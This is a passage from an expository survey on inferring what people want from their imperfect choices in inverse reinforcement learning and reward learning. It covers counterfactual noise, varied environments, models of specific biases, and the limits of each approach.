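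Choice frequencies can't say which answer is right. The table shows what would happen to 100 people like her if A became worth 2 instead of 1:

| Choice when A is worth 1 | Choice when A is worth 2 | People, with the same noise | People, with new noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | B | 12 | 3 |
| B | A | 15 | 24 |
| A | B | 0 | 9 |
| A | A | 73 | 64 |

Both columns have 27 people choosing B before the change and 12 after it, and differ only in who switches. Opinion polls that question different people each time have the same limitation. Steinhardt and Evans point out that if a candidate's support rises by 2 points after a speech, 2% of voters may have switched to her, or 6% may have switched to her while 4% switched away.

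A shop can predict how many customers would choose A after an improvement without knowing who would switch, because the answer is 88 either way. An assistant does need to know who would switch when it is deciding whether one particular woman made a mistake. If she chose B for a reason hidden from the observer, such as needing petrol, that reason would still apply in the imagined case, and removing the noise from the model would remove something she cares about. If her attention wandered, it is better to assume new noise in the imagined case, and removing the noise from the model helps her.

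Repeating a choice gives some evidence, as Wang and Wilson's repeated slot-machine games did. But nobody can repeat the same moment with a different value for A, so repeating the choice can't detect a reason that was present only once.

With more than two options, holding the noise fixed still doesn't determine what the person would have chosen after an intervention. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, show that different mechanisms can produce the same outcome probabilities as each other, both before and after an intervention, but imply different counterfactuals.

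In a hypothetical café, 40% of customers order water, 10% tea, 30% juice and 20% coffee. When coffee gets cheaper, its share rises to 50%. Under the softmax model, the other shares fall in proportion, to 25% for water, 6.25% for tea and 18.75% for juice. One mechanism that fits these shares assigns each customer a number between 0 and 1 and divides that range among the drinks in the order above, according to their shares. Tea drinkers have numbers from 0.4 to 0.5. After the price cut, juice covers 0.3125 to 0.5, so every tea drinker switches to juice because coffee got cheaper.

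With fixed Gumbel noise, 62.5% of the tea drinkers stay with tea and the rest switch to coffee. This result is much more sensible, but the sales figures support both mechanisms equally. Oberst and Sontag therefore add an assumption that rules out results like the switch to juice, and show that the Gumbel mechanism satisfies it. *Counterfactually Guided Off-policy Transfer in Clinical Settings* (2020) calls this assumption *counterfactual stability*. For cases with only two options, the paper cites a simpler assumption, *monotonicity*, which here would mean that improving A never moves anyone from A to B. Drawing new noise violates monotonicity for 9 people in the table.

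Oberst and Sontag apply their method to a simulation of sepsis treatment. The method picks out cases in which a machine-learned policy would probably have led to a very different outcome, so that experts can review them. This is a sensible way to use answers that rest partly on an untestable assumption. An assistant could similarly ask the person about the choices that its model marks as likely mistakes.

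### What varied environments reveal

Changing the environment instead of the person can reveal a lot about the reward, provided the observer knows the planner. For example, a week of roadworks would show whether the commuter has a flat reward of −26 for taking the motorway or a reward of −1 per minute, because she would move to the back road only in the second case.

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study an observer who can choose the environments. They show that the number of environments needed grows only with $\log(d/\epsilon)$, where $d$ is the size of the problem and $\epsilon$ is the permitted error.

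One would expect a logarithm if each environment can halve the remaining uncertainty. Suppose the best outcome is worth 1 to a person and the worst 0, and an observer wants to know what tea is worth to her. The observer offers her either tea or an even chance of the best and worst outcomes. If she takes the tea, it is worth at least 0.5, and the next gamble can have a 75% chance of the best outcome. Ten such choices narrow the value to within 0.001.

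Amin and Singh also give a procedure for observers who can't choose environments freely and see only a few demonstrations. It picks each new environment to rule out as many reward functions as it can. In a simple maze, it did much better than methods that used behaviour from a single environment. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) builds on this work by using several tasks to infer a reward that generalises to new ones. It notes that the ambiguity remains if a person and a machine share only one task, even when the person actively helps the machine learn her reward.

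Rawat and Rust describe later results with weaker requirements. Cao and colleagues (2021) proved that two environments can be enough to determine the reward function up to a constant, if their transition functions differ sufficiently. Yao and colleagues (2024) showed that observing experts with different planning horizons can identify both their rewards and their discount factors. This comes closest to running the horizon intervention on real people, though it requires the experts to want the same things.

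Some predictions can be made without knowing the exact reward function. Suppose the city introduces a motorway toll that bothers the commuter as much as five extra minutes. The motorway then averages −31 whether she has the flat reward or the per-minute one, so both predict that she will switch to the back road at −30. The two rewards give different predictions for roadworks because roadworks change what follows from her action, while the toll only adds a known cost. Rawat and Rust quote Kalouptsidi and colleagues (2021), who found that important classes of counterfactuals are robust in this way, though others are sensitive to the analyst's assumptions.

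Economists often fill gaps in the data by assuming the value of one action. Lee and colleagues (2026) studied readers of serialised fiction, who decide after each episode whether to pay for the next. They assumed that giving up on a story is worth 0, which let them separate readers' enjoyment of the current episode from their hope for later ones. They could then predict how readers would respond to different prices. Zero is reasonable for quitting a serial, but if such an assumption is wrong, the model can fit past behaviour perfectly and still mispredict what people would do under new conditions.

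All of these results still require the observer to make assumptions about the planner. Amin and Singh assume that the person being observed acts optimally. If a smoker who wanted to quit kept smoking through every change in price and place, an observer using their method would conclude that he valued smoking highly.

### Predicting an agent whose goal is known

Bellot and colleagues ask how well an observer can predict what an AI system will do in a new environment. The system chooses what it believes to be best, and it has accurate beliefs about what its actions do in the original environment. The observer can see how well each outcome serves the system's goal. Even under these very favourable conditions, the observer may be unable to predict what the system will do in the new environment.

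In one example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments. Treatment 0 helps 40% of patients and treatment 1 helps 60%. Blood pressure also matters. Among the 40% of patients whose blood pressure is good, treatment 0 helps half and treatment 1 helps everyone. Now suppose all patients also take a second drug, which makes their blood pressure good.

Nobody has seen how the other 60% of patients respond to either treatment when their blood pressure is good. Each treatment might help all of them or none, so treatment 0 could help anywhere from 20% to 80% of patients, and treatment 1 anywhere from 40% to 100%. Two AIs that had behaved identically until this choice could now choose differently. One might expect success rates of 20% for treatment 0 and 80% for treatment 1 and choose treatment 1, while the other expects 80% and 40% and chooses treatment 0.

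Bellot and colleagues give exact conditions for when an observer can rule out at least one decision after a specified intervention. Observing the agent in more environments narrows the range of possible beliefs. But if the agent learns only that something about blood pressure has changed, not how, the observer can't rule out any decision, however much past behaviour they have seen. Data on the new patients can narrow the range again, but in the example, knowing that 90% of them have the blood-pressure level in question still leaves both treatments possible.

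These limits are for the worst case, where the observer knows nothing about medicine beyond the record. A doctor who knew how the second drug worked could exclude many of the beliefs that the limits allow, and Bellot and colleagues show that mild assumptions about causes tighten the bounds. People are usually harder to predict because the observer doesn't know their goals, their beliefs are often wrong even in familiar situations, and they don't always choose what they think is best. The woman at the café is easy to predict because the observer can guess what she will believe when someone tells her the café is closed. Guessing what she would come to believe about an unfamiliar pension scheme is much harder.

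### A person without errors

An AI system that acts on what someone would choose without any errors also assumes that such a choice exists, which may not be true. Steinhardt warns that calling a variable in a model "the utility function" doesn't make it one, and that a person's preferences may not fit any utility function. The people who favour one bet when choosing and another when naming a price are consistent within each task, so removing their noise wouldn't resolve the conflict between the two preferences.

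There may also be several error-free versions of the same person. Some of Modirshanechi and colleagues' participants kept exploring a region of images that offered no money. An error-free version of such a participant would keep the attraction to novelty if it is a want, but not if it is a bias. The causal formula doesn't determine whether the attraction belongs in the reward function or in the planner.

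Even a well-defined ideal can be a poor guide to helping the actual person. Someone with a perfect memory would never write a shopping list, but an assistant that threw away a forgetful person's list for that reason would not be helping her. It would have to work out what she would want for her actual, forgetful self if she had a perfect memory.

One reply is to replace the idealised person's choice with the choice a real person makes after deliberating, which exists whether or not she has a utility function. For example, someone can show an employee what each pension contribution would pay her at 65, let her talk to an adviser, give her a week and record her decision.

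Deliberation has errors of its own, since a person's decision may depend on who advises her or which facts she hears first. An observer can check for this by varying the adviser and the order of the facts. If she reaches the same decision each time, that is good evidence of what she wants. If her decision changes, there may be no single answer to what she wants, which is a reason for the system to leave the choice to her instead of acting on a guess.

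People don't have time to deliberate about every choice, so a system would mostly have to predict what they would decide after careful thought. It could test these predictions by asking people to actually deliberate about a small random sample of choices. Even if its predictions were correct, the system would still have to choose which ones to act on. For example, it might predict both that a smoker will decide to quit after a week of talking to his doctor and that he will light a cigarette on the way home.

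## Models that replace random noise with specific errors

A human model can describe a particular mistake, such as forgetting something or giving in to temptation, instead of treating it as random noise whose level is set by β. Researchers have built such models for several kinds of mistake, usually keeping some softmax noise for the remaining errors. These models can explain the same behaviour in more ways than the noisy-optimal model can, so determining the reward requires extra assumptions or data.

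### Temptation on the way to lunch

Evans and colleagues built a model with two specific errors, false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting. The person's plans in the model also depend on whether she foresees her own lapses. Economists call her *sophisticated* if she does and *naive* if she doesn't.

Suppose a vegetarian café is worth 10 to a woman and a doughnut shop is worth 6, and she divides the value of anything $d$ minutes away by $1+d$. The nearest doughnut shop is 8 minutes from home. The café is 11 minutes away in another direction, on a route that passes a second doughnut shop after 9 minutes. Another route to the café avoids both shops and takes 13 minutes.

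| Where she is | Nearest doughnuts | Café by the short route | Café by the detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| At home | 6/9 = 0.67 | 10/12 = 0.83 | 10/14 = 0.71 |
| Outside the second doughnut shop | 6/1 = 6 | 10/3 = 3.3 | |

If she is naive, she sets off for the café by the short route and ends up eating doughnuts. If she is sophisticated, she foresees this and takes the detour.

The naive walk is informative because someone who simply preferred doughnuts would have gone to the nearer shop. An observer who knows how she discounts, and that doughnuts are worth 6, can infer that the café is worth more than 8, because she set out for it, and less than 18, because she stopped for doughnuts.

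In practice the observer doesn't know how a person discounts future rewards. Evans and colleagues' observer therefore uses Bayes' rule to infer which of many combinations of rewards, beliefs, discounting, foresight and noise explain the person's choices. After someone chose doughnuts twice and the café once, it gave a 59% probability that she preferred the café, whereas a version without hyperbolic discounting inferred that she preferred doughnuts. The 59% is barely better than even, but it rises if the observer's prior gives heavy noise a low probability.

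The extra possibilities also create ambiguity. If the observer knows that a noodle shop has closed but isn't sure that the person knows, the detour could also mean that she is on her way to eat noodles.

Evans and colleagues tested their model by asking 120 people to rate explanations for the two walks. The participants had already seen two trips that suggested a preference for the café. They rated giving in to temptation highest as an explanation for the short route, and avoiding temptation highest for the detour. This is good evidence that the model explains behaviour much as people do. The walker was fictional, though, so the result can't show that either the model or the participants are right about what someone wants.

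### Wrong beliefs about the controls

A person can also plan well while being wrong about what her actions do. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018), Reddy, Dragan and Levine keep the softmax but replace the real transition function with the one the person believes is correct.

Suppose a hotel guest thinks that turning the shower dial left makes the water hotter, but it actually makes the water colder. If she turns it left, an observer who assumes that she understands the dial will conclude that she wants cold water. An observer who already knows that she wants a hot shower can instead infer her false belief. When she later turns the dial right, this second observer can work out, without being told, that she wants cooler water, and turn the dial left for her.

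Reddy and colleagues follow the same steps. They first watch people do tasks with known rewards and look for the beliefs that make the observed actions most probable. They then use those beliefs to infer what a person wants in a new task, or to replace her action with one that will have the effect she expected. Their method can in principle infer beliefs and rewards together, but they found that this usually made the beliefs too hard to learn.

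One task with a known goal isn't enough to identify the guest's beliefs. If she only ever wants hot water, the observer can't rule out that she thinks every turn of the dial makes it hotter. Reddy and colleagues suggest either watching several tasks with different goals or assuming that her mistakes come from mixing up real actions, such as left and right. Both approaches made the inferred beliefs more accurate in simulations. Ordinary IRL failed to recover the rewards of simulated people with false beliefs, but succeeded when it used the beliefs their method had inferred.

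They also studied 12 people playing Lunar Lander, in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft. The inferred beliefs about the game's physics explained the players' actions better than the real physics did, and the researchers used these beliefs to correct the players' controls.

The method assumes that a person's beliefs stay fixed. This would be wrong for the hotel guest, who would learn how the dial works as soon as the water ran cold. Reddy and colleagues think the assumption is reasonable for people who have practised with a machine and still find it hard to control.

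### Forgetting what one has seen

*More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2026) models someone who plans well with a faulty memory. The simulated person starts in a corridor with a room at one end that contains an object. She earns a reward by remembering the object and walking to the matching exit at the other end. At every step, each memory of the object has a probability θ of disappearing.

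With perfect memory, she looks once and goes straight to the right exit. At θ = 0.4, she stays to look several times. This is sensible because a single memory has a 22% chance of lasting three steps, while at least one of five equally fresh memories lasts that long 70% of the time. At θ = 0.7, she sometimes forgets on the way and goes back to check. At θ = 1, she guesses without looking. An observer who assumed perfect memory might conclude from the return trips that she liked the room.

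The observer tracks many possible values of θ and, for each one, simulates what the person might still remember. It gives more weight to the values that better predict the person's next action. Its error had fallen by 90% by step 45, and after 100 steps its average estimate was within 0.01 of the true θ.

Zhu and colleagues then trained an assistant that could remind the person of what she had seen or, for a larger penalty, tell her where to go. It rarely interrupted people with good memories, mostly reminded moderately forgetful ones, and gave directions to those who would forget a reminder at once. Knowing the type of error can therefore change what help a system offers. But as with attention-aware inverse planning, the observer already knew the person's goal, and here it also knew the form of her forgetting. The researchers tested only simulated people.

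Alanqary and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents within a Bayesian Theory of Mind*, allow for mistakes at three levels. A person can confuse her goal with a similar one, plan badly because she stops thinking too soon, or carry out an action she didn't intend. Someone spelling a word with lettered blocks, for example, might have the wrong spelling in mind, bury a block she will need later, or drop one. Unlike dropping a block, confusing the goal makes a whole series of actions wrong in the same direction. In two puzzle tasks, this model matched people's guesses about someone's goal better than the alternatives did.

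### Habits that last

The noisy-optimal model assumes that errors on different occasions are independent. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, drop this assumption without naming any particular bias. Instead of drawing a new random action each time, the person draws a whole policy once and then follows it:

$$P(\pi) \propto \exp(\beta\, J(\pi)),$$

where $J(\pi)$ is the total reward that policy $\pi$ can expect to earn. Better policies are still exponentially more likely, but someone who draws a policy with a mistake in it will repeat the mistake.

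Suppose the motorway is better for the commuter by 1 and β = 1. The table shows the chance that she takes the back road tomorrow. It treats a policy's value as its average reward per morning, and uses Laidlaw and Dragan's setting for how consistent people are. (They add up discounted future reward instead, which makes costly habits rarer.)

| Mornings already on the back road | Noisy-optimal model | Boltzmann policy distribution |
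|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 33% |
| 1 | 27% | 79% |
| 4 | 27% | 95% |

The change also affects what an observer would infer about her reward. Suppose the observer knows that she prefers one of the routes by 1, but not which one. Under independent noise, five mornings on the back road multiply the odds in favour of the back road by 148. With whole policies, they multiply the odds by only 2.5, because one habit could explain all five. By the same calculation, the smoker's ten cigarettes would multiply the odds that he wants to smoke by at most 7.4 instead of 485 million. This removes most of the false confidence, but the observer would still take the cigarettes as evidence for the wrong conclusion.

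There are far too many policies to list, so Laidlaw and Dragan trained a neural network to represent them. Its input includes a list of random numbers, and each list produces a different policy. They trained the network to produce policies that score well and differ from each other. This step requires the reward function but no human data. The observer then watches someone act and narrows down which policies that person might be following.

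They tested the model on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup. In all three kitchens, the noisy-optimal model predicted players' next actions no better than random guessing. The new model did nearly as well as one trained to imitate other people's games, even though it used data from only the current game, which lasted about three minutes.

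The comparison with random guessing makes the noisy-optimal model look worse than it is, because players stood still most of the time and a model could score well by predicting that they would do nothing. Without those moments, the noisy-optimal model did better, but still worse than the other two models.

Laidlaw and Dragan also used the models to train artificial partners. Partners trained with the new model generally cooperated better than those trained with the noisy-optimal one, but they played with a program that imitated people rather than with real people. Partners that could remember the player's earlier actions did about as well as those that couldn't, even though adapting to someone's habits was the main attraction of the model. Laidlaw and Dragan suggest that partners with memory may be harder to train.

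The experiments gave the model the reward, so they don't test whether it would infer rewards better. Laidlaw and Dragan expect that it would, arguing that a model that can't explain behaviour when the reward is known is unlikely to infer an unknown one. This is a fair criticism of the noisy-optimal model, but a model can predict a habit well without showing whether the habit is a mistake.

### Learning the planner from data

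Researchers can avoid specifying which errors people make by training a neural network to act as the planner. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried this on simulated people moving around a grid. The network takes a map and a reward function and produces a policy. Once it is trained, the observer can infer a person's reward function by adjusting the reward until the network's policy matches the person's behaviour.

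Any reward can fit any behaviour if the planner is unrestricted, so the researchers had to add assumptions. They assumed that a person plans in the same way on similar maps, and tried two ways of learning the planner. In the first, the algorithm was given the rewards for 7,000 of 8,000 maps, learned the planner from those, and inferred the rewards for the other 1,000. In the second, it was given no rewards, but the researchers assumed that the person was close to optimal. They first trained the planner, a neural network, to imitate optimal choices, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together.

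The simulated people included naive and sophisticated hyperbolic discounters, short-sighted planners, and people who were too confident or not confident enough that their moves would succeed. Each type had versions with and without softmax noise. The researchers measured how much of the possible reward a system would earn by acting on the inferred reward function:

| Planner | Share of possible reward |
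|---|---|
| Assumes perfect choice | 67.0% |
| Assumes noisy-optimal choice | 79.7% |
| Learned, no rewards known | 86.4% |
| Learned, most rewards known | 89.5% |

Learning the planner therefore gained 7 to 10 percentage points over the noisy-optimal assumption. But all four used the same kind of neural network, which only approximates planning. When Shah and colleagues replaced the network with an exact calculation, the rewards inferred from perfect demonstrators earned 98.1%, compared with about 87% for the learned planners.

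For all five types of biased demonstrator without noise, an exact planner that wrongly assumed they chose almost perfectly earned more than either learned planner. These demonstrators usually reached the best square in the end, and knowing which square was best was enough to earn most of the reward. The exact planner was much less reliable with noisy demonstrators. When softmax noise was the demonstrator's only fault, the exact planner earned 8.7% of the reward, while the learned planners earned about 91%.

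Shah and colleagues concluded that the benefit of learning biases was much smaller than the loss from approximate planning. For now, they recommended combining flexible learning with what is already known about human biases, and they expected better neural planners to help.

### Judgements that deserve different weights

A simpler change keeps the softmax but lets β vary. Fitting a single β to each person can't represent someone who chooses carefully in one situation and carelessly in another. Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, gives every state its own value, so that the probability of a trajectory becomes

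$$P(\zeta) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{s \in \zeta} \beta(s)\, R(s)\Big).$$

As with a single β, one person's behaviour reveals only the product of β and the reward $R$. Lerner therefore proposes observing several people who share a goal, such as players of the same game. They all have the same $R$, but each has their own β.

A shared goal doesn't solve the problem by itself. If the reward and β can take any value in each state, doubling the reward in one state and halving everyone's β there has no observable effect. The method therefore also depends on restricting both to weighted sums of a few features of the state, as Lerner does. It remains largely untested, because Lerner recovered the parameters of a toy example but didn't manage to run the rest of the planned experiments.

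Horter and colleagues vary β between comparisons. An AI judge estimates the probability $D$ that a cognitive bias influenced the rater's choice, and the comparison then gets

$$\beta = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(c - D)}},$$

where $c$ is a threshold and $k$ sets how sharply β falls around it. With $c$ = 0.5 and $k$ = 10, a choice with a 20% probability of bias gets a β of 0.95 and one with an 80% probability gets 0.05. Suppose three raters choose a biased answer and one chooses the correct answer. If the judge gives these probabilities, the three biased labels have a combined weight of about 0.14 and the correct one has a weight of 0.95, so training favours the correct answer.

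The judge looks at the rater's answer as well as the question, so a rater who avoids the error in the Linda problem keeps her full influence. The drawback is that the judge can overrule a large majority. When biased labels outnumbered correct ones five to one, the method still produced a language model that answered 53.5% of the test questions correctly, compared with 1.8% at a fixed β. On a question of taste, though, the same mechanism would replace the raters' preferences with the judge's.

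### Differences that raters don't notice

Raters may split evenly between two answers because the answers are equally good, or because one is much better in a way that takes effort to see. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models the log odds that a rater picks one answer over another as

$$\eta + \beta\,\Delta,$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference in reward that she would find after full consideration, β is how much attention the comparison gets, and η is a default leaning, for instance towards confident answers. Both η and β can differ from one comparison to the next.

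Uneven attention can make the standard reward model rank answers wrongly even when most raters get every comparison right. In an example from Xing, answers A, B and C are really worth 2, 1 and 0:

| Comparison | Real difference | Attention (β) | Share who pick the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |
| A and C | 2 | 0.2 | 60% |
| B and C | 1 | 2 | 88% |

Perhaps C contains an error that is obvious next to B but easy to miss next to A, which is longer and more careful. With equal numbers of each comparison, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry rewards are about 1.11 for B, 0.98 for A and 0 for C, with B highest because it beats C so clearly.

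Developers can sometimes detect the problem by checking whether the log odds around a loop of comparisons add up to zero, as Bradley–Terry requires. Here they are 0.4 for A over B, 2 for B over C and −0.4 for C over A, which add up to 2.

Xing looked for such loops in 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. Loops accounted for 4.2% of the variation in the log odds, compared with the 2.5% that chance would produce on average. No single set of scores fits those votes exactly, but the misfit was very small and no longer clearly significant when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side. Loops can also arise from combining votes from people with different tastes, so inattention may not be the cause.

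### Who decides what counts as a mistake

Each of these models needs someone or something to decide which parts of a person's behaviour reflect what they want and which are mistakes. That distinction is uncontroversial in some of the models and doubtful in others.

| Model | What settles whether a choice was a mistake | A person it could misread |
|---|---|---|
| Evans and colleagues | The researchers' list of biases | Someone who enjoys stopping for doughnuts on impulse |
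| Reddy and colleagues | How the controls really work | Someone who is experimenting with them |
| Zhu and colleagues | The goal that the researchers specify | Someone who goes back to the room because she likes it |
| Laidlaw and Dragan | The reward that the researchers specify | A commuter who takes the slow road for the view |
| Shah and colleagues | Known rewards, or the assumption that people are nearly optimal | A smoker who wants to quit and never manages it |
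| Lerner | The assumption that everyone shares a goal | A player who is trying to do something else |
| Horter and colleagues | An AI judge, corrected with labelled examples | A rater with a good reason for an unusual choice |
| Xing | What the developer wants raters to judge after full consideration | A rater who prefers an answer she can read quickly |

Facts can settle whether someone misunderstands a dial or has forgotten what she saw, but not whether choosing the doughnuts was a lapse. Evans and colleagues count the café as the woman's preference if its value is higher before discounting, which gives her judgement when planning lunch priority over her judgement at the shop door. Many people would agree with that choice, but it is a normative assumption that her behaviour can't confirm.

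Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model reinterpret people's stated preferences risks paternalism, but reply that they do so only where long-standing psychological experiments have shown people to choose less rationally. This defence is reasonable for the Linda problem, where one answer is mathematically impossible, but weaker for a bias such as attachment to sunk costs. Someone who finishes a dull book because she has already read half of it may just like finishing things.

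### The cost of flexibility

Adding parameters to a human model can only improve its best fit to the behaviour already observed, but it also increases the number of reward functions that fit equally well. If 62% of raters prefer one answer to another, the log odds are 0.5. In Xing's model, the first answer could be better by 0.5 with β at 1, or better by 5 with β at 0.1. It could also be worse by 1, if β is 1 and a default leaning adds 1.5. Xing proves that if the leanings are unrestricted, any set of rewards can fit any pattern of choices. This result for ratings corresponds to Armstrong and Mindermann's result about planners.

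Shah and colleagues' experiments show that choosing a model by its predictive accuracy can select one that infers rewards badly. In one version, they trained the planner and the rewards together without first teaching the network to plan well. On new maps, this version correctly predicted 72.4% of the actions of perfect demonstrators, compared with 63.6% for the version that started from perfect choice. It was also the best predictor for every type of person they simulated. Yet a system acting on its inferred rewards earned only 2.6% of the maximum possible reward, compared with 86.4% for the other version. The planner and the rewards had adapted to each other, and nothing required the inferred rewards to match what the person wanted.

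A more flexible model can help, because an observer who considers several explanations of a person's behaviour may avoid being confidently wrong. But when a system has to act and the remaining explanations call for different help, it needs separate evidence about the planner and the reward.

Response times are one possible source of information about how large the difference between two options is. Xing analysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close, and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. The time taken gave a little information about the size of the difference, whereas a single choice gave almost none. Rating companies could record response times cheaply. But a rater who skims two long answers may also decide quickly, so a short time doesn't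 always mean the difference was obvious.

Tasks with known rewards give stronger evidence, because every departure from the best action is then evidence about the planner. The observer still has to assume that the person plans in the same way when the reward is unknown. Shah and colleagues consider this reasonable for variations on one task, but expect people to have different biases in different tasks. An observer can be sure of the reward mostly in games and exercises that an experimenter sets, and someone's mistakes in landing a simulated spacecraft may be of very little use in predicting the mistakes she makes with her pension.
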